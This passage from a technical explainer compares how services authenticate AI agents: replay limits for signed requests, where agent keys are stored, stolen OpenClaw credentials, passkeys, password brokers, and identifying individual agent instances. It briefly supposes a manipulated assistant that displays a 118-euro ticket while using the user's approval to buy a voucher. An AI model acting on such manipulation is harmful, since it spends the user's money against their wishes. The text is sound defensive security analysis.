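$$N = r \times W$$

of them, where $r$ is the number of requests per second and $W$ is the window in seconds during which it accepts a proof. With 500 requests a second and a 60-second window, that is 30,000 identifiers. If the service stores each one as a 32-byte hash, the list takes up about one megabyte. Fett and colleagues recommend storing hashes or refusing unusually long identifiers, so that an attacker can't fill the memory with enormous ones.

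The list grows if the service tolerates clocks that run fast. AAuth accepts a timestamp up to one window ahead of the service's clock, so a request stamped 60 seconds in the future would stay valid for 120 seconds after it arrived. To catch every repeat, the service has to keep each record until the signature expires. In the worst case, with every agent's clock a minute fast, it would hold 60,000 records. With the same traffic, a service that processes signed orders in batches and accepts orders up to twelve hours old would hold 21.6 million.

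Memory is cheap, though, and sharing the list is usually the harder problem. If ten machines handle the seller's orders, each with its own list, and requests go to them at random, a repeated order has a nine in ten chance of reaching a machine that has no record of it. A shared list fixes this, but every order has to wait for a lookup in a common store. Fett and colleagues accept that this can make strict single use infeasible.

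AAuth's optional record of past requests can make a new request look like a replay. It identifies each request by the key's fingerprint, the creation time in whole seconds, the method, the host and the path, without a random identifier or the query string. If Mara's assistant sends two different fare searches to the same path in the same second, a service that follows Hardt's suggestion would refuse the second as a replay.

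### Clock errors and proofs made in advance

A service with a 60-second window will refuse every request from an agent whose clock is ten minutes slow. AAuth has a specific error for a clock that is too far ahead, and advises agents and services to synchronize with a time server. Services could instead widen the window, but that would also give thieves more time to replay a stolen request.

Because the agent writes its own timestamps, it can write false ones. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who generates proofs for future dates on a bank computer, then uses them at home, without the key and outside the bank's controls. Similarly, malware on Mara's laptop could take five minutes to sign a proof for every minute of the following day and send them all to the attacker. A service that receives one of these proofs can't tell whether the sender still has access to the key.

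A proof that contains the access token's hash works only with that token, so proofs made in advance become useless when it expires. A thief who also stole the refresh token could use a prepared proof to get a new access token, but couldn't have prepared a proof for using the new token because its hash didn't exist yet. Fett and colleagues therefore advise services that don't use nonces to issue only short-lived access tokens.

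Server nonces close the gap almost completely. If the seller wants a nonce, it refuses the first request and sends one with the refusal, and the assistant retries with the nonce in its proof. The seller can then include the next nonce in a successful reply, so only the first request needs an extra round trip. The seller can also build the time into the nonce and measure the proof's age by its own clock, so errors in the assistant's clock don't matter.

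An agent may use the same DPoP nonce for many requests until the seller replaces it. The nonce shows that the agent made the proof recently, but not that the proof is unused, so the seller still needs its list of identifiers to catch an immediate repeat. With HTTP message signatures, a service can be stricter and send a new nonce for each signature it requests. AAuth builds on those signatures but defines no nonce mechanism. An AAuth signature does cover the token sent with it, so signatures made in advance expire with the token, which lasts at most an hour if it identifies Mara or records an authorization. Malware still running on the laptop can get around all of these protections by fetching a nonce and signing it immediately, so controlling access to the key is a separate problem.

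### Relay, and the connection that nobody signs

Naming the host in the proof defeats a relay by a dishonest travel site, but it doesn't stop an attacker on the path to the right host. Suppose someone has broken into the proxy in front of the ticket seller. The assistant signs a valid order for `tickets.example`. The attacker reads it in the proxy, holds it back, and sends a copy over a different connection. Every signed field is correct, and the list of used identifiers doesn't help because the attacker's copy arrives first. With DPoP, the attacker could also change the passenger's name.

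Channel binding ties a proof to the connection that carries it, so the proof is useless on any other connection. Mutual TLS has this property because the client signs the messages that set up the connection. DPoP proofs, WIMSE proof tokens and HTTP message signatures lack it, which is why the AIMS draft (Kasselman et al.) warns of relay and replay. The mitigations it lists make a copied message less useful, but the service still can't tell which connection the message first travelled over.

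Channel binding is hard to combine with proxies. An honest proxy, like the attacker, takes a request from one connection and sends it over another, so a check that stops the attacker also stops the proxy. The seller could run mutual TLS all the way to its own application so that no proxy can read the order, but it would lose whatever it used the proxy for. If it keeps the proxy, the best it can do is require agents to sign everything that matters in the order. The attacker can then delay or drop the order but can't turn it into a different one.

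### What AAuth signs, and why it doesn't use mutual TLS or DPoP

Every AAuth request carries an HTTP message signature that covers the method, the host (called the authority), the path and the `Signature-Key` header. Hardt chose these four because each blocks a substitution and an agent can work them out on any platform, even in a browser. Signing the method stops a thief from turning a request to read a booking into a request to delete it. Signing the host and path keeps the signature from working at another site or another address on the same site.

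The `Signature-Key` header carries the agent's token, which contains its public key. If the signature didn't cover this header, a thief could try to replace the key with a different one constructed to fit the existing signature. The usual security guarantee for signatures doesn't rule this out, because it only prevents someone without the private key from signing a new message for a given public key.

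The standards support their security claims with prose arguments and stated assumptions rather than formal proofs, and such arguments can miss details like this one. Backman and colleagues describe an attack from 2019 research that exploits it. In the ticket example, a thief intercepts the assistant's signed order, writes a different order, and constructs a key that makes the assistant's signature valid for the new order. The seller accepts the thief's order and signs a confirmation that quotes only the signature from the request. The thief passes the confirmation to the assistant, which finds its own signature in it and treats it as acceptance of Mara's order. The seller can prevent this by signing more of the request in its confirmation. AAuth's signed key header makes the substitution much harder in requests because the key is part of the signed text, so changing the key also changes the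 text for which the signature must be valid.

AAuth's four components leave out the query and the body. AAuth requires a signed hash of the body on requests to a person server and on the person server's requests to an access server, which applies a service's policy and issues tokens. These bodies determine what the agent may do. For ordinary services, the hash is optional unless the service requires it in its published settings. Hardt argues that services have varied interfaces, including streamed uploads that are hard to hash in advance. Making the hash optional makes sense for file storage, but it's a poor default for a ticket seller, whose orders are in the body. If the seller doesn't require the hash, AAuth protects the price and the passenger's name no better than DPoP would.

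Hardt objects to mutual TLS mainly because it authenticates a connection, while a service may have different requirements for different requests. A ticket seller could let anyone look up timetables, ask for an agent's identity before a fare search, and require authorization before a purchase. He adds that mutual TLS requires an infrastructure for issuing and revoking certificates, and that it doesn't work through proxies. The objection about proxies is the strongest. The objection about infrastructure is overstated, at least for OAuth, because Campbell and colleagues also allow self-signed certificates. A service can also apply different rules to different paths under mutual TLS, though it normally has to request the certificate before it knows which path the client wants. Hardt still considers mutual TLS the right choice inside a company's own infrastructure, where one organization controls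 both ends and everything between them.

Hardt objects that DPoP needs an access token to protect. Mara's assistant has no token that an unfamiliar seller accepts, so it can't use DPoP to introduce itself. In AAuth, it can introduce itself with its first signed request. The difference is real, but it is one of purpose, and Fett and colleagues don't claim that DPoP identifies clients. Hardt also criticizes OAuth because anyone who holds an access token can use it, but that isn't true of a token that the authorization server has tied to a key. He recommends DPoP for existing OAuth systems.

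DPoP is the easier choice for a seller that already runs an authorization server. It has been a published standard since September 2023, it fits into the seller's existing OAuth exchange, and its server nonces guard against proofs made in advance in a way AAuth currently doesn't. AAuth is more attractive for a seller that expects agents it hasn't dealt with before, if the seller can accept a protocol that is still one person's draft. Both leave it to the seller whether to keep a list of recent requests and require a signature over the body, and DPoP supports body signatures only through an extension.

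## Where is the key kept on the device, and who can make it sign?

A copied ticket order is of little use to a thief, but a copied private key would let them sign new orders for as long as services trust that key. Mara's assistant has to keep its key on her laptop and be able to use it while she is doing something else. Other software on the laptop may be able to use it too.

### A key in an ordinary file

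The simplest place for a key is a file in the user's home folder. Malware copied such a file on 13 February 2026, according to Paubox's *First infostealer malware caught stealing OpenClaw AI agent credentials*. The victim ran OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people install on their own computers. Hudson Rock, a security company that studies data stolen by malware, found that the malware had taken several files from the victim's `.openclaw` folder. One, `device.json`, contained the private key that identifies the device. Another contained a token for the gateway, the program through which other software reaches the assistant. The malware also took the assistant's notes about its user.

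According to The Hacker News' *Infostealer Steals OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), Hudson Rock's chief technology officer thinks the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf program for stealing passwords and other secrets. It ran a general routine that collects files with certain extensions and folder names, rather than one aimed at AI agents.

OpenClaw was already using public-key cryptography. SonicWall describes its device identity as a signing key pair, which a client presents with a token or password when it connects to the gateway. The malware copied both the key and the gateway token. Hudson Rock established the theft on one machine. It says the thief could sign messages as the victim's device, and could connect to the assistant remotely if the victim had exposed the gateway's port to the network, but it doesn't report that either happened.

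File permissions can keep other people's accounts out of Mara's files, but malware she runs by accident has her permissions. Encrypting the file helps only if the assistant doesn't store the decryption key next to it, and an assistant that starts by itself usually has to store that key somewhere.

Agents add a risk because many of them can read files. If a model asks its file tool to open `device.json`, the private key becomes part of the model's input and may end up in a log or in a message to a website. Kasselman and colleagues spell out that the AIMS rule against giving the model access to the agent's credentials also covers any credentials that its tools and services need. An agent that can open all of its user's files and keeps its key in one of them breaks this rule, even if its developer never meant to show the model the key. AIMS doesn't require hardware storage, but a developer who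 keeps the key in a file has to put that file out of reach of the agent's tools.

### Keys that programs can use but not read

A web page can ask the browser to create a non-extractable key. The page's code can then ask the browser to sign with the key but can't read the private key. Hardt (2026) suggests this in *AAuth Bootstrap Guidance* for agents that run in a web page. The browser stores each site's keys separately, so scripts on other sites can't use them, and clearing a site's data destroys its keys.

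This stops a malicious script in the agent's page from copying the key, but the script can still call the signing function and get valid DPoP proofs, as InfoQ's *The DPoP Storage Paradox* points out. The usual alternative is to keep the key on the application's own server, which costs more to run and puts many users' keys in one place, as Drift did with its tokens. Where that isn't practical, InfoQ suggests keeping the key only in memory, so that the attacker can't use it after the browser session ends.

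A non-extractable key is also only as safe as the browser software that protects it. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) argue in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* that sophisticated malware can read the files and memory where a browser keeps its cookies, and that software alone can't reliably prevent this on any operating system. The same argument applies to a private key that the browser protects in software.

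Hardware key stores keep the private key away from the main operating system. Many Windows computers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), Apple devices have a Secure Enclave, and some Android phones have a secure chip called StrongBox. The hardware generates the key and never releases it. To sign an order, the assistant sends the hardware a hash of the order and receives a signature.

| Where the key is | What this stops | What it leaves open |
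|---|---|---|
| File in the user's home folder | Copying from other people's accounts on the computer, if the file permissions are right | Any program running as the user can copy the key, including the agent's own file tools |
| Non-extractable browser key | Copying by scripts, whether in the agent's page or on other sites | Scripts in the agent's page can request signatures, and malware may be able to copy the key from the browser's files or memory |
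| Secure Enclave, StrongBox or TPM | Copying by malware | Malware on the device may be able to request signatures |

### A long-lived key that signs only renewals

Hardware signing can be slow, and an agent may send hundreds of requests an hour. Hardt therefore recommends two keys. The durable key lasts as long as the agent's installation and signs only when the agent renews its credential with the agent provider. An ephemeral key signs the requests to services, and the agent replaces it at every renewal. The credential is an agent token, in which the provider ties the agent's identifier to the current ephemeral key. A renewal takes five steps:

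1. The assistant generates a new ephemeral key pair.
2. It uses the durable key to sign a short statement that contains the new public key.
3. It sends the statement to the agent provider in a request signed with the new ephemeral key.
4. The provider checks both signatures, finds the enrolment that belongs to the durable key, applies its own policy, and returns an agent token for the new key.
5. The assistant signs its requests with the new key until the next renewal, then discards it.

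The durable key's signature shows that the request comes from an installation the provider has enrolled. The ephemeral key's signature shows that the sender holds the key the new token will name.

An agent token typically lasts an hour. Hardt suggests 5 to 15 minutes for higher-risk uses, and AAuth allows at most 24 hours. At each renewal, the provider can check the account and the state of the device again, and refuse a new token if something is wrong. A provider may also use one durable key for everything, and a service such as the ticket seller can't tell whether the key behind an order is ten minutes or two years old.

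In Hardt's draft, a phone app would keep the durable key in hardware and the ephemeral key in memory, and an agent in a web page would keep both in the browser. The section on desktop applications such as Mara's assistant is marked "TBD", with one sentence saying that the durable key is intended to be in the Mac's Secure Enclave, a Windows TPM or a Linux equivalent, and the ephemeral key in memory. The section on existing implementations is also "TBD". The draft is informational, so AAuth providers can do something else. It is dated 6 May 2026 and expires on 7 November, and no newer version appears to have replaced it.

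People who run an agent under their own web domain can act as their own agent provider. Hardt uses a single key in that case, because there is no separate provider to renew with. Anyone who steals that key can issue agent tokens for the whole domain. He recommends storing it in hardware, but one option he lists, Linux's Secret Service, is an interface to a software keyring and doesn't by itself put a key in hardware.

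### How long a stolen credential stays useful

A thief who steals only an agent token cannot use it at any service that checks signatures, whereas a bearer token with lifetime $L$, stolen at age $t$, would work for the remaining $L - t$.

A thief who copies the ephemeral key can also use it for the rest of the token's lifetime, $L - t$, because the matching token is sent with every request and is easy to get. A theft at a random moment gives the thief $L/2$ on average, which is 30 minutes with one-hour tokens and 12 hours with 24-hour tokens.

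With the durable key, the thief can keep renewing until the provider revokes the enrolment. If that takes a time $R$, the thief can renew just before the end and use the last token until it expires, for a total of up to

$$R + L.$$

This assumes that services don't hear of the revocation sooner. Salesloft revoked Drift's tokens twelve days after the first known misuse. If Mara's provider took as long, the maximum exposure would be:

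| What the thief has | 15-minute tokens | 1-hour tokens | 24-hour tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent token only | None | None | None |
| Ephemeral key and token | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 24 hours |
| Durable key | 288 hours 15 minutes | 289 hours | 312 hours |

Short-lived tokens help a lot if the thief has the ephemeral key, but hardly at all if the thief has the durable key. The harm then depends on how soon someone notices the theft. Hardt advises providers to let users revoke an installation themselves and to watch for unusual renewals. For example, two computers renewing the same identity would produce more renewals than the provider expects.

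The middle row also applies only to a single theft. Malware that stays on the laptop can copy each new ephemeral key from the assistant's memory, and a hardware key store doesn't prevent this because it holds only the durable key.

### Asking the key store to sign

An attacker who can get a signature on demand doesn't need to steal the key. The hardware signs the hash it receives and can't determine whether the hash is for a train ticket or a gift voucher.

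An assistant that has been manipulated into ordering the voucher gets a signature through the normal process. Storing the key more securely would not prevent this, because every program involved is legitimate.

Malware can also call the key store directly. Hardt writes that hardware narrows the threat to malicious code inside the agent application itself. That is reasonable for phones, where the operating system normally prevents one app from using another's keys, but too optimistic for most laptops. W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), a draft web standard for protecting browser sessions, says that any program running as the user will probably still be able to sign.

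The two-key design could let such malware obtain a token for use on another computer, an attack Hardt doesn't discuss. In step 2 of a renewal, the durable key signs a statement containing a new public key. Malware could submit a public key whose private half is on the attacker's own computer. The provider would then issue a token for that key, and the attacker could use the token from anywhere until it expired.

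The malware might also sign statements in advance, as it could with DPoP proofs, and the attacker could use them for renewals after Mara had cleaned her laptop. Hardt mentions a nonce from the provider only for occasional checks of the device. If the provider required a nonce in every statement, the attacker would lose access when the last token expired, usually within an hour of losing control of the laptop.

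### Which program is asking?

The key store or the operating system can refuse malware only if it can identify the program requesting a signature. Phones do this fairly well because each app has its own storage and keys. Desktop systems generally give all of a user's programs access to the same things. Google's Daniel Rubery wrote in a request for a design review that local malware on these systems can generally access anything the browser can.

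Code signing is a partial answer. A developer signs an application before publishing it, and the operating system can check that signature when the application contacts another program. When Anthropic's Claude application asks to connect to the password manager 1Password on a Mac, 1Password accepts it only if the signature is valid, the signing identity is on a list of approved partners, and the publisher is Anthropic's verified Apple developer team. Claude's application then gives each agent session a name, and 1Password creates separate keys for each session. A session has to prove that it holds its own keys when it makes a request, so it can't use a login that the user approved for another session.

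However, 1Password has to trust the application to describe its sessions accurately. It also accepts that an attacker who can run code as the user or as an administrator may be able to interfere with these protections. Code signing works less well for agents that run as scripts, because the operating system checks the signature on Python, which is the same whichever script is running.

Mara could instead give the assistant its own account on the laptop. Programs running under her account then couldn't read the assistant's files, and normally couldn't use keys stored for its account. If the OpenClaw victim had done this, malware in the victim's own account would probably not have gotten `device.json`, unless it had administrator rights. The separation also protects Mara's files and browser cookies from the assistant, but she has to share every document and calendar the assistant needs. A separate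 account doesn't help if the malware arrives through the assistant, for example in a package that a coding agent installs, because the malware then runs in the assistant's account.

A sandbox restricts which files, network addresses and system services a program can use, even within one account. Here it is most useful if the key stays outside the sandbox. The assistant runs inside and sends its order to a small signing program, like the separate component that Bu suggested, which checks the order against Mara's limit before requesting a signature from the hardware. The signing program must receive the order itself, because neither it nor the chip can read the purchase details from a hash.

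### Bound browser sessions in Chrome

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) brings hardware keys to ordinary website logins, which matters for agents that work in their user's browser. The site keeps its usual session cookie and adds a second one that expires quickly. Helme, in *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials*, describes how this works at Report URI, a web security company:

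1. After Mara logs in, the site sends a header that asks Chrome to bind the session.
2. Chrome generates a key pair in the laptop's hardware and sends the public key with a signature.
3. The site checks the signature, stores the public key and sets the short-lived cookie.
4. When that cookie expires, Chrome holds back the next request and contacts the site's refresh address.
5. The site sends a challenge, Chrome returns a signature over it, and the site sends a new cookie. Chrome then lets the waiting request continue.

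DBSC still relies on a short-lived bearer cookie, so a thief who copies the cookies can use them elsewhere until that one expires, which Helme says happens within minutes. AAuth is stricter because its agent token is useless without a signature on each request. DBSC has the advantage of leaving most of a website unchanged.

Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) announced DBSC in February for desktop Chrome 145, with TPM support on Windows first. In April, Ackerman and colleagues announced its public availability on Windows in Chrome 146. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) reports that DBSC has been generally available and on by default for Google Workspace users in Chrome on Windows since 28 May.

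Chrome began gradually rolling out Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) to Mac users with version 147. Helme writes in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS* that it was still off by default in the source code for every system except Windows, and that his own Mac was in a control group without it. According to Report URI's documentation, no other browser has shipped DBSC. Websites also have to add support, and Report URI had turned it on for only 10% of its users when Helme wrote his article.

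Ackerman and colleagues report a significant reduction in session theft for protected sessions at Google. This is plausible because the method directly targets stolen cookies, but they give no figures, so it's hard to say how much session theft remains.

According to W3C's draft, DBSC doesn't stop an attacker who is still on the device from using the session there. It also fails if malware has taken over the browser when the session begins, because the malware can then bind the session to a key the attacker controls.

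DBSC falls back to normal cookies when a browser doesn't support it or a laptop lacks the hardware, so nobody gets locked out. Helme found that at Report URI, a page that loaded right after login sometimes overwrote the record of the new key. The server then found no key, treated the browser as unsupported, and accepted the cookie alone. No error appeared, and the logs showed successful registrations. Logins through a company's single sign-on system may also fail to bind to a key unless the site delays its request to the browser.

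Google is considering software keys for devices without secure hardware. Helme decided against them in his own system because he thinks the hardware guarantee is the whole value of DBSC. A software key would still stop a thief who took only the cookies, but malware that can read the browser's memory could probably take the key too. It seems reasonable to offer software keys as long as sites can tell them apart from hardware keys.

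If Mara's assistant works through her Chrome profile, DBSC makes the cookies there less useful to a thief. It doesn't help the ticket seller distinguish the assistant from Mara, since both use the same session. It also doesn't cover OAuth tokens that a separate assistant application holds. The FIDO Alliance presents DBSC as protection for browser cookies and DPoP as protection for OAuth grants, so an agent that uses both kinds of access would need both protections.

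### Passkeys for approval

A passkey is a key pair that a person uses to log in to a website. The site sends a challenge, and the person's device signs it after a touch, a face scan or a PIN. Passkeys may not suit agents, because WebAuthn, the web standard behind them, was designed for people logging in deliberately. W3C's DBSC draft gives this design as one reason for not building on WebAuthn, since silent use would need a different kind of key.

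If Mara's assistant makes 40 fare searches and then places one order, it needs 41 signatures. Asking her to touch a sensor for each one would defeat the purpose of having an assistant, and she would probably stop reading the prompts before the order came up. A single prompt for the order would interrupt her only when her money is at stake. Hardt suggests using WebAuthn in roughly this way, when an agent enrols and later for sensitive operations. A phone's key store can also require a fingerprint each time the durable key signs a renewal, which would mean one prompt an hour. But an overnight task would stop at the first renewal until Mara woke up.

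A touch proves that someone was there, but not that they understood the request. The usual passkey prompt shows the website but not the price, so Mara has to rely on whatever page or application shows her the order. A manipulated assistant could display a ticket for 118 euros and use her approval to buy the voucher instead. The ticket seller or the authorization server should therefore show her the final order on a page the assistant can't change.

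Hardt mentions that passkeys can fail when people switch between Chrome profiles, use a browser window embedded in another application, or log in by scanning a code with a second device. Providers that require passkeys need another method for these cases. Some passkeys also sync between a person's devices, so a passkey doesn't necessarily show which laptop the agent is on.

### Passwords that the model never sees

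Many sites still offer only a password login. A credential broker is a program that keeps the password and enters it for the agent, so the password doesn't have to pass through the model. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes one broker, which is in beta for paying Claude customers on the Mac.

Claude's way of logging in through 1Password follows the AIMS rule. When Claude reaches a login page, it asks 1Password for access to that site. 1Password shows the user which login Claude has requested, and the user can approve it with a fingerprint, choose another or refuse. The 1Password browser extension then fills in the password and submits the form. Claude doesn't read the page while this happens, and if the login fails, the extension clears the password before Claude can look again. Claude sees the username, the name of the saved login and the sites it belongs to.

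Approval applies to one agent session. The extension keeps the approved login encrypted in memory until the task ends, the browser closes, or nine hours pass. It fills in a password only on a site that matches the saved login, so a lookalike ticket site can't get Mara's password by tricking the model. The extension also hides its own buttons while Claude controls the page, so Claude can't click them to reach other logins.

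The password still reaches the website, where it is as reusable as if Mara had typed it. 1Password accepts that the site and any script on the login page can read the password after the form is submitted. A malicious script could send it to a thief, who could log in from another computer until Mara changed it. A one-time code makes this harder at sites that require one, but a thief who acts quickly may be able to use the code too.

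1Password's protections also end once Claude has logged in, and Claude's own safeguards then have to control what it does on the site. If Mara's assistant used such a broker, her fingerprint would approve the login but not the purchase. As with a shared password, nothing at the ticket seller would stop the assistant from buying a season pass.

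## How can a service tell which agent instance is calling?

Even if the assistant signs with its own key, the ticket seller may be unable to tell one copy of it from another. Suppose Mara runs it on her laptop and on a desktop computer. A fault makes the laptop copy book and cancel the same seat forty times in an afternoon. The seller wants to stop that copy and keep taking orders from the desktop. Whether it can depends on what the identifier in the request names:

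| The identifier names | In this case | It lasts until | Blocking it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | The company behind the assistant | The company changes its domain | Everyone who uses the company's agents |
| The product | The assistant as an application | The company registers it anew | Every copy of the assistant |
| The installation | The copy on the laptop | Mara reinstalls it | The laptop copy |
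| The running process | The program since it last started | The next restart | The laptop copy, until it restarts |
| The task | "Buy a ticket for Friday" | The task ends | One purchase |

Here the seller needs the installation. Someone investigating a disputed refund might care more about the task.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, adds the model to the list of things an identifier may name. Two deployments of the same model weights have the same identity at that level, even if they behave differently, so a model's name wouldn't help the seller either. The survey also cites a finding that 21.9% of organizations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which don't distinguish one agent from another.

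### Two copies, one client identifier

An OAuth `client_id` usually identifies the product. If Mara approves the assistant on both computers, the authorization server issues two access tokens with the same `client_id` and the same `sub`, which identifies her. The tokens may differ in the hash of the key that each computer holds. The seller could block the hash of the laptop's key, but the block would fail as soon as the assistant on the laptop replaced that key.

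OAuth's designers have known about this problem since before OAuth 2.0 was finished. In *OAuth Client Instance Extension*, Richer (2010) used almost the same example, a person who authorizes one application on a laptop and a desktop. He proposed that each copy send a name, which the authorization server would show to the user. Mara could then see which grant belonged to "laptop" and cancel it. But each copy chose its own name, so a misbehaving copy could pick a different one, and Richer required the server to tell users that the name was unverified.

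The argument resumed in 2013, when the IETF's OAuth group was working on dynamic registration, which lets a program register itself with a server and receive its own `client_id`. Hunt (2013), in *Charter*, objected that copies of an application had always shared an identifier, and that if each copy got a different one, administrators couldn't recognize the application or revoke all its copies at once. Richer replied that a client had always meant a particular copy of the code, as seen by a particular server. Mike Jones, another participant, wrote that the OAuth standard had no concept of a client instance. The registration standard published in 2015 includes an optional `software_id` that stays the same across copies, so a server can record both the application and the copy. AIMS suggests that clients use a web address as their identifier with unfamiliar services, but every copy normally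 gives the same address, so the identifier doesn't distinguish between copies.

Thirteen years later, the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed the same ambiguity in a joint session at IETF 127 in November 2026. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the session examined the assumptions behind client identifiers, but she doesn't report a decision. She agrees that the field hasn't been precise about the difference between software and one instance of it. She thinks the right identifier depends on why a service wants one, and that some services don't need to identify the agent at all. A seller that wants to know who pays for an unwanted ticket needs evidence of what Mara authorized, and the software's name provides very little.

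### Naming the instance in the token

*Client Instances Are Actors, Not New Clients*, by Karl McGuinness, proposes keeping the `client_id` that all copies of an agent share and adding an identifier for the copy that is calling. McGuinness describes a company that can see that its planning agent acted for Alice but not which running copy did so. After a break-in, the company can't tell whether to revoke one copy or disable the whole client.

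McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion*, defined a signed statement that identifies one running copy. He has since replaced that draft with another. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, applies the method to agents, including those on people's own computers. For Mara's laptop it would work like this:

1. The assistant generates a key pair and logs in to its platform, the company behind it, through Mara's account there.
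2. The platform signs a statement that contains the assistant's public key and an identifier for this instance.
3. The assistant sends the statement to the authorization server with its normal OAuth request.
4. The server checks the statement and issues an access token that names the instance and works only with its key.

The main claims in the token might be:

```
{
  "aud": "https://tickets.example",
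  "sub": "mara",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://assistant.example/instances/sess-41"
  },
  "cnf": { "jkt": "...hash of the laptop's public key..." }
}
```

The `act` claim names the party that makes the request on Mara's behalf. The platform must not derive the instance identifier from the key, so that the identifier stays the same when the key changes and the seller's block stays in force. The server must also refuse new token requests that lack the statement. Otherwise, a misbehaving copy could omit the statement and look like any other client.

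The platform can undermine this by assigning identifiers carelessly. If it gives one identifier to a pool of agents, the seller can't block one without blocking them all. If it gives a blocked agent's identifier to a new copy, the new copy is blocked too. McGuinness forbids both practices but notes that the authorization server can't detect them from the statement.

His draft also defines an instance more narrowly than the seller needs. It counts a single session or task as an instance, so the laptop copy could start a new session and arrive with a new identifier. The seller would then have to report the old identifier to the platform, which can look up the session and act against the installation.

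This is one person's draft, published in July 2026. The OAuth group has a more established draft on a related mechanism (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026), listed at version 09 in *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*. The mechanism lets a client instance present a signed statement about its key. According to McGuinness, it authenticates the instance to the authorization server but doesn't define how an access token should identify that instance.

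### Identifiers inside one organization

Companies with many servers had to identify running programs long before AI agents existed. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, gives each program an identifier that resembles a web address, such as `spiffe://shop.example/fare-search`. Here `shop.example` is the trust domain, a group of systems under one authority, and `fare-search` is the program. When a program starts, an issuing service checks properties of the process, such as the account it runs under, and then gives it a short-lived certificate or token that contains the identifier.

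The certificate also contains the program's public key, so the program can use mutual TLS to prove that it holds the matching private key. SPIFFE's own token format is a bearer credential without such a key, which WIMSE's Workload Identity Token adds. According to the IETF's July notes, the WIMSE group hoped to finish specifying these certificates and tokens before the November meeting.

Workload identity can distinguish copies of one agent only if the issuer gives each copy its own identifier. Otsuka and colleagues write that it can distinguish thousands of simultaneous copies, but SPIFFE lets the issuer decide whether to assign separate identifiers, and in many companies all the copies of `fare-search` share one identifier.

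A company can also use these credentials outside its own systems. The IETF's *OAuth Client Registration on First Use* (2025) describes how an OAuth server could automatically register a program the first time the program presents a SPIFFE credential. The server still has to trust the issuer, which is reasonable when a known company runs both the issuer and the machines. The ticket seller has no such reason to trust an issuer on Mara's laptop. According to the IETF's notes, Brian Campbell made a similar distinction in July, placing WIMSE inside a trust domain and OAuth outside it.

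### Identifiers across organizations

AAuth is meant for callers like the laptop copy. The agent provider gives it an identifier such as `aauth:k7q3p9n2@provider.example`, in which the part after the `@` is the provider's domain. When an order arrives, the seller checks the identifier in five steps:

1. It reads the agent token in the `Signature-Key` header and finds the provider's address there.
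2. It fetches the provider's public keys from that address, unless it already has them.
3. It checks the provider's signature on the token and the expiry time.
4. It checks that the key in the token is the one that signed the order.
5. It looks up the identifier in its own records.

The seller needs only the provider's keys to check any number of installations. The identifier stays the same when the assistant replaces its ephemeral key. Hardt's guidance for providers ties the identifier to the installation's durable key, so the desktop copy counts as a different agent. The provider doesn't need to know that both agents belong to Mara. Her person server, the service that represents her in AAuth, can group them.

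This would let the seller block the laptop copy, but only in the two access modes that reveal the agent's identifier. In the other three, the seller sees whom the agent acts for and the agent's current signing key, which may change every hour. Hardt left the identifier out on purpose. If a seller could see an agent's provider, it could refuse customers of a provider it disliked, and Mara would lose her history with the seller when she switched products. But without the identifier, a seller in one of those three modes has no lasting way to block one faulty copy without also blocking Mara.

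Blocking an installation also works much better against faults than against fraud, because someone who reinstalls the assistant gets a new durable key and, under Hardt's scheme, a new identifier. A provider can make this harder by enrolling only paying customers or limiting how often each can enrol, but the seller can't tell from the identifier whether the provider does either.

### Web Bot Auth and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

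Web Bot Auth, which an IETF working group is developing from proposals by Cloudflare and others, lets websites recognize automated visitors. The visitor signs its requests with HTTP Message Signatures and names a domain that publishes the matching public key. The site fetches the key and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the request comes from whoever controls that domain, normally the operator. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent browses from OpenAI's servers and signs as `chatgpt.com`, regardless of which user it is working for.

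An operator could publish a separate key for each copy of its agent, but the basic scheme gives a website no way to know that it has done so. Web Bot Auth is also poorly suited to software on private laptops. If the company put its signing key into every copy of Mara's assistant, any customer could extract the key and sign as the company. The company could instead keep the key on its own servers and sign requests there, but then it would have to see every request.

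Visa introduced the Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 with Cloudflare's help, applying the same idea to shopping. Visa approves agents and makes their public keys available to merchants. An approved agent signs each request with a timestamp, a nonce and a tag that shows whether it is browsing or paying, and can also send signed details about the customer and the payment. A ticket seller could learn that an approved agent is calling and that the customer is Mara. It couldn't tell whether the order came from her laptop or her desktop unless each had its own registered key, and Visa's approval doesn't work that way. That may be enough for a merchant that mainly wants to keep out fraudulent bots.

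### How attestation works

An agent provider that enrols a new installation receives a public key and a claim about the software that holds it. Both could come from a script on a rented server. Attestation adds a signed statement from the device or its platform. If Mara also put the assistant on her phone, the provider could check it like this:

1. The provider sends the assistant a fresh nonce.
2. The assistant generates a key in the phone's secure hardware and asks the platform for evidence about the key and the application, passing on the nonce.
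3. The platform returns signed evidence that contains the nonce or a hash of it.
4. A verifier, which may be the provider itself, checks the signature against the manufacturer's published root key, compares the nonce, and decides whether the phone and the application meet its policy.
5. The provider issues a credential for the key, and the assistant shows that credential to services.

The nonce prevents an attacker from reusing evidence that the phone produced before malware infected it. The evidence must also cover the public key. Otherwise, an attacker could submit evidence from a healthy phone with a key from another machine.

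*WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) places a separate program, the identity proxy, between the agent and the issuer of its credential. The agent proves that it holds its key, and the proxy collects evidence from the operating system and the hardware, so the agent doesn't have to describe its own condition. The issuer can repeat the check at every renewal. The draft expired on 1 September.

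What the evidence covers differs by platform:

| Mechanism | What the evidence can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Attest | The key is in the Secure Enclave, and the request comes from the provider's published application on a genuine Apple device | What the application does after it starts |
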